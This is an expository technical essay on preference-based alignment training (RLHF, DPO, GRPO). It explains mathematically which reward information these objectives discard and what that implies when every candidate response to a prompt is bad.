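# What alignment training loses when only relative rewards within a prompt count

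## How models are trained on comparisons and relative rewards

Alignment training comes after a language model has learned to predict text. Developers collect feedback on the model's answers and use it to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The feedback can come from people, from another model, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right. Many common methods compare several answers to the same question and shift the model toward the better ones. How good the answers are by any standard outside that set matters less, and sometimes not at all.

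### Basic terms

A prompt is the input to a model, such as a question or the conversation so far, and a response is one answer to it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response and samples one each time it runs. The model is called a policy and written π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. The candidate set is the set of responses that a training step compares or scores for one prompt. A reward, r(x, y), is a number for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x.

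The terms "policy" and "reward" come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and moves toward the actions that earned more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the language-model version is simpler than most. The whole response usually counts as one action and earns one reward, and it doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so each prompt is in effect a separate small problem.

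Rewards can carry several kinds of information. Suppose Ana views three flats and scores them 9, 8 and 5 out of ten, where 5 means just fit to live in. The order of the flats is ordinal information. The sizes of the gaps between them are cardinal information. Here the first two flats nearly tie and the third is well behind. In another town, Ana scores three flats 5, 4 and 1. The order and the gaps are the same, but now only the best flat is fit to live in. The two sets of scores differ in level, which is how good something is against a fixed standard rather than against the other options.

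Ana's friend Ben also scores flats. A gap of three points might mean a damp bedroom to Ana and an ugly carpet to Ben. The unit is the size of one point, and two people's units are comparable if a three-point gap counts as much for one as for the other. Even if Ana and Ben agreed on the unit, they could still disagree about the level, meaning which score marks a habitable flat. The same issue arises between prompts, since a three-point gap on a medical question may not count as much as a three-point gap on a request for a limerick.

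### Why developers collect comparisons

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that annotators are asked to judge concrete outputs because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it in advance. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

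These reasons favour judging responses over writing them, but they do not by themselves favour comparisons over scores. Developers have used both. Lambert describes a rating scale from 1 to 5, on which 3 means "acceptable, but nothing special" and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Such a rating records how good a response is in absolute terms. However, the common practice is to train on rankings and keep any ratings as supplementary data.

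Some projects collect richer judgments and then simplify them. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, annotators marked how strongly they preferred one of two responses on an eight-point scale, and the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training the reward model. Users of UltraFeedback, a public dataset with a rating for each response, typically pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower one. A pair rated 5 and 4 is then treated the same as a pair rated 2 and 1. Lambert points out that the winning response in such data is often merely better than the alternatives, rather than correct.

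### Reward modelling and RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons to train a policy in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people prefer. They then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022. According to Lambert, its developers first trained it on example answers, then used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

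The first stage needs a link between rewards and choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\eta\,[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The factor η sets how strongly reward differences affect choices. When η is near zero, annotators choose almost at random, and when it is large, the response with the higher reward nearly always wins. Lambert and Rafailov et al. both set η to 1, as do the formulas below. Two responses with equal rewards then each win half the time, and a response that is 2 points ahead wins about 88% of the time.

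Developers fit the reward model by making the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta)\big], \qquad \Delta_\theta = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Here r_θ is the reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and θ are its adjustable parameters. The annotator preferred y_w to y_l, Δ_θ is the winner's lead in the reward model's scores, and 𝔼 is the average over all comparisons in the dataset. A pair adds about 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. The pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order therefore influence training the most.

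In the second stage the developers maximise the expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The outer average runs over prompts and the inner one over responses that the policy π produces. The reference policy π_ref is the model from which training starts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from it. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's responses. The weight β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

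This problem has an exact solution if the policy can take any form at all:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy π* multiplies the reference probability of each response by an amount that grows exponentially with the reward divided by β. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all responses to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to one. A one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds against a rival by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Halpern and colleagues warn that, for this reason, errors that look minor in the reward model can become large ones in the policy.

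### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by reading the exact solution backwards. If a reward determines the best policy, then the best policy also reveals something about the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

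The last term would be very expensive to compute, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another response to the same prompt, and in that subtraction the term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\log\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

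The symbol π_θ is the policy in training, with θ now standing for the policy's parameters. The logarithm on the right measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response since the start. Multiplied by β, it gives r̂_θ, the implicit reward, which takes the place of a reward model's score. The loss falls as the winner's implicit reward climbs above the loser's. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, by a larger amount when the implicit rewards have the pair in the wrong order. (Because both changes happen together in one network, what the loss controls is the gap between them.)

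DPO works from a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy does not have to generate new responses during training. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and holding short dialogues. It became popular because it needs less computation. Lambert lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

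### Group relative policy optimization

Reinforcement learning for language models usually determines whether to make a sampled response more likely by subtracting a baseline from its reward. The difference is called the advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, the baseline comes from a value function, a second network that predicts at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward is still to come.

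Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces that prediction with a simple average. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it because a value function is typically about as large as the policy, which costs memory and computation, and is hard to train accurately at every token when only the last one receives a reward. For each prompt the policy generates a group of G responses, a reward model or checking program scores them, and response i gets the advantage

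$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where r_i is its reward, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose four responses earn 8, 6, 5 and 1. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.55, so the advantages are about 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57. Training reinforces the first two, leaves the third alone and suppresses the last.

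The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has a compact version of the full objective, which training maximises:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\right]$$

𝔼 is the average over prompts and the groups of responses sampled for them. The ratio ρ_i is the probability of response i under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number. Once a response's ratio has moved that far in the intended direction, its advantage no longer changes the policy. The final term is the same penalty used in RLHF. The original version, in *DeepSeekMath*, applies the formula to each token, and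 all tokens in a response share one advantage.

Shao and colleagues drew 64 responses per prompt and set β to 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They also thought their method suited reward models, because developers usually train those models on comparisons between answers to the same question. Comparing responses within a group uses the reward model only for the kind of comparison its training data covered.

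Variants of GRPO differ in how much information they keep from the rewards. Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation because it enlarges the advantages on prompts where the rewards hardly differ. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that, in one version, keeps only the ranking. A response ranked k-th out of n gets the reward (n − k)/(n − 1), so the four responses above would earn 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 whatever their original scores. The third response, which had an advantage of zero, now falls below the average and becomes less likely. This version discards the scores because, according to the paper, reward models produce numbers over a wide and unstable range.

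Developers now combine these methods. Tülu 3's training, as Lambert summarises it, included about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. The last stage of training for DeepSeek's R1 used both checkable problems and reward models for general preferences. Many projects that train on checkable answers also drop the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference policy.

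### Two questions

RLHF, DPO and GRPO all learn from differences between responses to the same prompt, so some changes in the rewards don't affect what the policy learns. This raises the question of what the policy learns from a prompt when every response is bad. For example, if a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, every candidate response might name a dangerous dose. An annotator can still pick the least dangerous one, and if the scores differ at all, some responses will be above the group's average.

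Preferences also differ in strength. One annotator may choose a response because it reads slightly better, and another because the alternative could have got somebody hurt, but the dataset records each choice as one winner and one loser. This leaves open what happens to the difference in strength once training combines thousands of such choices across many prompts and people.

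## Which changes in reward leave each objective unchanged

We can find out which properties of the rewards affect a training method by changing the rewards and checking whether the trained policy changes. If adding 12 to every reward for a prompt has no effect, the method does not depend on the level of those rewards. If doubling them has no effect, it does not depend on their scale either.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, built a general framework on this idea. They group together all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data and so can't be distinguished, however much of it is collected. This ambiguity does no harm in uses where every reward function in the group leads to the same policy, but where they lead to different policies, even unlimited data may produce the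 wrong one. A later training step can't recover information that an earlier one discarded, because it has only the earlier step's output.

### Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt

Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). With a large enough c(x), four terrible scores become four excellent ones. In the Bradley–Terry model the constant disappears in the subtraction:

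$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = \big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Adding the same amount c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x changes neither the choice probabilities nor the loss. Rafailov and colleagues extend the proof to rankings of several responses using the Plackett–Luce model, in which the chance that a response comes first is exp(r) for that response divided by the sum of exp(r) over all of them. Adding c(x) multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(c(x)), which cancels. The same happens for second place and every later place.

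In the optimal RLHF policy, the normalising constant Z(x) absorbs the change:

$$Z'(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{[r(x,y)+c(x)]/\beta} = e^{c(x)/\beta}\,Z(x)$$

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{[r(x,y)+c(x)]/\beta}}{Z'(x)} = \frac{e^{c(x)/\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{c(x)/\beta}\;Z(x)} = \pi^*(y\mid x)$$

We can also show this without exponentials. A policy's probabilities for one prompt add up to one, so adding c(x) to the reward changes every policy's expected reward on that prompt by the same amount. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't depend on rewards, so the best policy stays the same.

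The DPO loss contains no rewards, only the policy's probabilities and the annotators' choices. The true reward affects it only through those choices, and the first proof showed that c(x) doesn't change how likely they are. DPO's implicit reward r̂ does have a level, but the level carries no information about quality. Because the policy's probabilities add up to one, the implicit reward always satisfies

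$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 1$$

Rafailov and colleagues proved that among rewards that differ only by some c(x), exactly one meets this condition. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with true rewards of 9 and 8. With β at 1, their implicit rewards are about 0.38 and −0.62. The implicit rewards are the same if the true rewards are −8 and −9.

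For a group-mean baseline, the mean rises by as much as each reward does:

$$r'_i - \mathrm{mean}(r'_1,\dots,r'_G) = \big[r_i + c(x)\big] - \big[\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + c(x)\big] = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

The standard deviation depends only on these differences, so GRPO's advantages stay the same whether or not the developers divide by it.

The baseline might seem to be what removes the level here, but the level would have no effect on average even without one. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of expected reward, which is the direction of change in the parameters θ that raises it fastest. The constant contributes

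$$\sum_y c(x)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = c(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = c(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Probabilities that always add up to one can't all rise together. In a real training step, which sees only a few sampled responses, a large constant makes the update noisier, and a baseline reduces that noise.

### PPO on a learned reward

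PPO is an exception in practice. Its baseline is a value function's prediction, which doesn't immediately change when a constant c(x) is added to the rewards for prompt x. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO is not invariant to this shift when training starts with the same initial value function. Consider the simplest case, where each response is one token long, and two training runs start with the same policy, value function and batch of responses. If the rewards in the second run are higher by c(x), so is every advantage. When c(x) is large and positive, the second run at first reinforces responses that the first suppresses. The two runs agree again only when the second value function has learned to predict rewards that are higher by c(x).

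This sensitivity doesn't help PPO tell good prompts from bad ones when the reward model is trained on comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine c(x), so the level of the learned reward is partly an accident of training. Wu and colleagues saw PPO's sensitivity to this level as one source of its instability. Their alternative, P3O, samples two responses to each prompt and updates the policy using only the difference between their rewards. On a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's in 57% of comparisons. This is early evidence for relative rewards, but P3O also removes the value function and treats each response as a single action, so shift invariance may not explain the whole result.

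### Three classes of objectives

The common objectives fall into three classes, depending on which other changes to the rewards leave them unchanged. Social choice theory uses a similar test to classify measurements of people's welfare.

| What the objective discards | Changes with no effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Level | r + c(x) | Bradley–Terry, DPO, rewards minus the group mean |
| Level and unit | a(x)·r + c(x), with a(x) above zero | GRPO with the standard deviation |
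| All sizes | Anything that keeps the order of the responses to each prompt | Rankings, majority labels |

In the second row, a(x) can differ between prompts, so a reward gap of 5 on one prompt may count the same as a gap of 0.01 on another. Methods in the first row measure reward gaps in the same unit on every prompt.

Bradley–Terry and DPO belong in the first row only if annotators choose as the model assumes. Both methods learn from wins and losses, so they can infer the size of a gap only from how often one response wins. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object that datasets typically contain a single comparison for each pair, which gives no frequency. This objection isn't decisive, because a reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs. They also argue that how often a response wins is the wrong measure of how much better it is. Nearly everyone prefers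 a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The better response wins close to 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two gaps the same size. If developers record only the majority's choice for each pair, the frequencies are lost and both methods belong in the bottom row.

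### A group of four bad responses

Suppose four responses to a prompt earn rewards of −9, −8, −8 and −3 on a scale where 0 is just acceptable, so all four are unacceptable. Their mean is −7 and their standard deviation is about 2.35.

| Reward | Reward minus mean | Normalised advantage |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | −2 | −0.85 |
| −8 | −1 | −0.43 |
| −8 | −1 | −0.43 |
| −3 | +4 | +1.71 |

Adding 12 to each reward gives 3, 4, 4 and 9, which are all acceptable, but neither column of advantages changes. Training therefore pushes the policy toward the last response just as strongly as before.

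Now suppose the rewards are −9, −9, −9 and −8.99. After subtracting the mean, the best response has an advantage of only 0.0075, so a method that only subtracts the mean barely changes the policy. Dividing by the standard deviation raises that advantage to 1.73. This is slightly larger than the best response's normalised advantage in the first group, even though the best response is 5 ahead of the next-best response there and only 0.01 ahead here. Normalisation preserves the ratio between gaps within a group, so in the first group the gap between −3 and −8 is still five times the gap between −8 and −9.

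The value of 1.73 is also the largest possible in a group of four. Normalised advantages add up to zero, and their squares add up to the group size G. If one response has advantage A, the other G − 1 advantages add up to −A, and their squares add up to at least A²/(G − 1), which happens when they are all equal. So

$$A^2 + \frac{A^2}{G-1} \le G \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |A| \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

The limit is 1 for a pair, about 1.73 for a group of four and about 7.9 for a group of 64. It also applies to bad responses. A response that scores 0.01 points below three others with equal scores gets −1.73, and so does one that scores a million points below them.

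In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) proved this bound. They also proved that as one reward in a group grows without limit, the advantages of all the others converge on a single value. If the −3 in the first group were 1,000, the difference in advantage between the responses scored −9 and −8 would shrink from 0.43 to about 0.002.

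### What GRPO optimizes

These figures describe a single training step. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) worked out where repeated steps lead by looking for stationary policies, which further training would not change. They ignored the clipping of large updates.

With groups of two, each advantage is +1 or −1, whatever the size of the gap. GRPO with pairs therefore belongs with the methods that discard all sizes, and it learns only how often each response beats another sample from the policy. With very large groups, the stationary policy satisfies

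$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1 - \dfrac{r(x,y) - \bar r(x)}{\beta\,\sigma(x)}}$$

where r̄(x) and σ(x) are the average and standard deviation of the reward under the policy π itself. (This is a fraction and not an exponential because GRPO's usual estimate of the KL penalty has the gradient of a KL divergence with the two policies swapped.) Multiplying every reward for a prompt by ten multiplies both r − r̄ and σ by ten, so the policy stays the same. Vojnovic and Yun point out that dividing by σ amounts to replacing the penalty weight β with β·σ. When a policy concentrates on one response, σ shrinks, and so does the effective penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

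Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that the reference policy gives equally often, and β is 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*. If the better answer's reward is 0.01 higher, the optimal RLHF policy gives that answer about 56% of the time. GRPO's stationary policy gives it about 98% of the time with groups of two and 99.96% with very large groups. If the reward is 5 higher instead, the RLHF percentage rises to practically 100%, but the GRPO percentages don't change.

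Without the division by the standard deviation, the reward part of GRPO's objective becomes

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}[r(x,y)]\Big)$$

where π_old is the policy that generated the group. The second average doesn't depend on the new policy, so training maximises expected reward, as RLHF does. The factor 1 − 1/G appears because each response's own reward is part of the mean it has to beat. It is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't affect how prompts count against each other. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) confirms the factor for right-or-wrong rewards, where the quantity that training raises is simply the average pass rate.

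Dividing by the standard deviation gives some prompts more weight than others. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that, when groups are large, GRPO in effect maximises 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the probability of a right answer. This function rises with p, so more right answers are always better, but its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The slope is 2 for a question that the policy gets right half the time and about 10 for one that it gets right 1% or 99% of the time, so a one-point gain in accuracy counts about five times as much on the very hard or very easy question. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this difficulty bias is why Dr. GRPO leaves out the standard deviation. The rescaling doesn't change which answers are best for a single question, but it matters when improving on one question means doing worse on another.

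### When losing the level does no harm

Whitfill and Slocum ask what information a developer needs to choose between whole models. They assume that the developer has consistent preferences over models, and that mixing two models with the same third model never reverses which is better. Under these and two more technical assumptions, the value of a model is a sum over prompts:

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

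The reward r(x, y) here includes how much the prompt x matters. The assumptions rule out some reasonable preferences. For example, a developer might want a model to answer two phrasings of a question the same way, which no sum of separate scores for each prompt can express.

Their first result is that two rewards r₁ and r₂ rank all models identically if and only if

$$r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

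The number a must be the same for every prompt, but b(x) can be any function of the prompt. Such a change preserves the order of the models' values. The probabilities for each prompt add up to one, so b(x) adds the same total to every model's value, and multiplying all values by a doesn't change their order.

Conversely, suppose the two rewards rank all models identically. Then the value under r₁ must be an increasing function of the value under r₂. Under either reward, a half-and-half mixture of two models has a value halfway between theirs, so this function must be a straight line, and the first value equals a times the second plus a constant. The value under r₁ − a·r₂ is therefore the same for every model. Shifting probability from one response to another on a single prompt x can't change that value, so r₁ − a·r₂ must equal the same number, b(x), for all responses to x.

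This result is the best theoretical argument that relative rewards are enough. If a model must answer every prompt, the information that all answers to one prompt are bad can't help improve it, because any other model would have to choose from the same answers. A method in the first row of the table loses only b(x), so it can still find the best model.

This argument treats the prompts as given, but in a conversation the model's response affects what the user writes next. Adding a constant to every reward in one situation can then make it worthwhile for the model to steer the conversation there. Skalse and colleagues describe a narrower kind of change, called potential shaping, that is always safe when actions have later consequences. It adds a bonus for reaching a situation and subtracts it on leaving, with an adjustment for how much future rewards count. The level of the rewards also matters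 when someone uses them to choose between responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, note that adding c(x) doesn't change any comparison within a prompt but can change which responses a developer keeps when filtering a dataset.

### Why order alone is not enough

Whitfill and Slocum's second result is that no algorithm using only ordinal data can always pick the best feasible model, meaning the best one that training could produce. The proof needs only two models, which differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response on the first prompt, and model 2 on the second. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so that one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. Their ordinal data are identical, so any such algorithm must choose the same model for both, and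 one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those as well.

In the paper's example, model A corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on two other prompts, an improvement worth 0.2 on each. Model B wins on two prompts out of three, but model A is better overall by 100 to 0.4.

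The same reasoning applies to methods that discard only level and unit. If GRPO had a perfect reward function and sampled a good and a bad response to each of these prompts, the advantages would be +1 and −1 on all three. Subtracting the mean without dividing would give +50 and −50 on the medical prompt and +0.1 and −0.1 on the others. GRPO and ordinal methods can still choose correctly in such cases. The theorem shows only that they can't always do so, and it doesn't estimate how often they fail. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response, so that the data include the size of each gap.

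### Do feasible models force trade-offs?

The second result assumes that training cannot produce every possible policy. If it could, the best model would give the best response to every prompt. Ordinal data would be enough to identify that model, and it would stay the best however much weight a developer put on each prompt. The sizes of the gaps matter only if improving one response means improving another less.

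The penalty for moving away from the reference policy creates one such conflict. Whitfill and Slocum treat it as a mathematically equivalent limit on the total distance a model can move, so movement used on one prompt isn't available for another. With β at 1, the optimal RLHF policy multiplies the odds of the better medical response by e¹⁰⁰ and the odds of the better-spelled response by only 1.22. An algorithm given only the order of the responses can't divide the movement this way. Projects that drop the penalty don't have this source of conflict.

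A network's limited capacity could also force trade-offs between prompts, because the same parameters produce every response. To test this, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. They conclude that DPO makes these trade-offs without any information about which trade-offs are worth making.

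The measurement shows only that progress was uneven in one run. It doesn't rule out a model that is better on all 100 examples. A loss can also rise because the annotator's label was wrong, or because what the model learned from its training data didn't carry over to a new example. If putting more weight on some comparisons improved results on those and worsened results on others, that would be evidence of a real conflict. The paper's training runs with willingness to pay hint at this, since the resulting model did better than DPO where responses differed in substance and worse where they differed in style.

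## What the mathematics predicts when every candidate is bad

Whitfill and Slocum's argument that losing the reward level does no harm is about the best policy that training could produce. A single training step compares only a handful of responses to a prompt, and if all of them are bad, it can still make some of them more likely.

### Advantages that sum to zero

If a group of G responses earns rewards r₁ to r_G with mean r̄, the advantages after subtracting the mean add up to

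$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)=G\bar r-G\bar r=0$$

Unless all the rewards are equal, at least one advantage is positive, however bad the responses are. If every sampled answer to a parent's question about a child's medicine names a dangerous dose, training reinforces the least dangerous answer. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

When every response in a group is bad, graded rewards, such as a reward model's scores, still give the above-average responses positive advantages, because the scores rarely tie exactly. If a program instead marks each response simply right or wrong, the rewards in an all-wrong group tie, so every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the policy.

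Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, found that failed responses can receive positive advantages in practice. They trained a model to judge which of two solutions to a coding or maths problem was correct. The model earned 1 or 0.5 for rating the correct solution higher, and −1 or −2 otherwise. In one case a wrong judgment earned −1 in a group whose mean was −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125. Seven judgments at −1 and one at −2 would give this mean, and training would then reinforce seven of the eight wrong judgments. In a batch from early in a GRPO run, 18% of the responses were failures with positive advantages.

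### Why the average update still points the right way

A positive advantage for a bad response in one group doesn't mean that training favours bad responses in the long run. For each sampled response yᵢ, the update adds the advantage times ∇log π(yᵢ | x), the direction that raises the log-probability of that response fastest. As the previous section showed, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change this update on average, and neither does subtracting any baseline that doesn't depend on which response the policy sampled.

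The group mean doesn't quite qualify as such a baseline, because it includes the response's own reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, handle this by separating out that reward:

$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G-1}{G}\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\Big)$$

The average inside the brackets covers only the other responses, which the policy sampled independently, so it qualifies. Subtracting the group mean therefore gives, on average, the exact gradient of expected reward multiplied by the factor (G − 1)/G from the previous section. Its direction is the same as with the raw rewards, which keep their absolute level.

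The final result is also the same in a simple setting where a policy chooses among a few actions with fixed rewards and one action is best. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that training in this setting ends up choosing the best action with probability one, whether it uses no baseline or the policy's true average reward as the baseline. With the average as baseline, every update after some point makes the best action more likely. Without a baseline, some updates keep making it less likely if some worse action has a positive reward.

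### An example with three responses

Suppose the policy has three possible responses to the parent. A and B name dangerous doses, and A's is worse. C is a safe refusal that tells the parent to ask a pharmacist. Each response has an adjustable number z, called a logit, and the policy turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, π(i) = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The exact gradient of expected reward with respect to each logit is the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward, which is −6.3 here.

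| Response | Probability | Reward | Exact gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | −8 | −0.765 |
| B | 0.45 | −6 | +0.135 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | +0.63 |

B's logit goes up, although B is a dangerous answer and the calculation uses the full absolute rewards. B is slightly better than the policy's average answer, so shifting probability to B raises the average reward. B's logit starts to fall once the average reward rises above −6. With small steps, B's probability rises from 45% to about 50% before probability shifts to C.

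Now suppose training samples groups of two and subtracts the mean. The table shows how each kind of group moves the logits.

| Group | Chance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40.5% | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| A and C | 9% | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| B and C | 9% | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Two of the same | 41.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.3825 | +0.0675 | +0.315 |

The average is exactly half the gradient in the first table, as the factor (G − 1)/G predicts. Groups containing only A and B push the policy toward B. Groups that include C are less common, but they push it back much harder.

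### Where the averaging argument stops

The correction from C depends on the size of the reward gaps, so dividing by the standard deviation weakens it. In groups of two, the division leaves only the order of the rewards, so C's lead of 6 over B counts no more than B's lead of 2 over A. The average change in the logits becomes −0.2475 for A, +0.1575 for B and +0.09 for C. B's logit now rises almost twice as fast as C's, whereas under the exact gradient C's rises almost five times as fast as B's.

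The correction also depends on sampling C. With C at 10%, about 43% of groups of eight would not contain it. If C's probability were 0.1%, about 94% of groups of 64 would not contain it. The average over all possible groups would still be right, but a training run draws a limited number of groups and changes the policy after each one. If C never comes up, every informative group contains only A and B, which moves the logits in the proportion −1, +1, 0. The policy then settles on B, and C's probability shrinks toward zero. The theorem from Liu and colleagues rules out this outcome only for training that runs forever, in which the policy eventually tries every action.

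Many developers also drop groups in which all the rewards are equal. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect for right-or-wrong rewards in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. If p is the policy's chance of answering correctly, the true advantage of a right answer is 1 − p. The group mean equals p on average across all groups, so there is no bias. Once the tied groups are dropped, the mean is on average too high for hard prompts, where p is below a half, and too low for easy ones.

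For example, suppose p is 0.01 and groups have eight responses. Every remaining group contains at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 0.125, and a right answer gets an advantage of at most 0.875 instead of 0.99. If developers divide by the standard deviation, the advantage is at most 2.65 instead of 9.95.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models learn too little from hard prompts, but this conclusion needs qualifying when advantages only subtract the mean. The dropped groups would have added nothing to the update, so leaving them out doesn't change its average direction on a prompt, though it can change how much the prompt counts. Developers who resample a hard prompt until they get a group with differing rewards give that prompt more weight.

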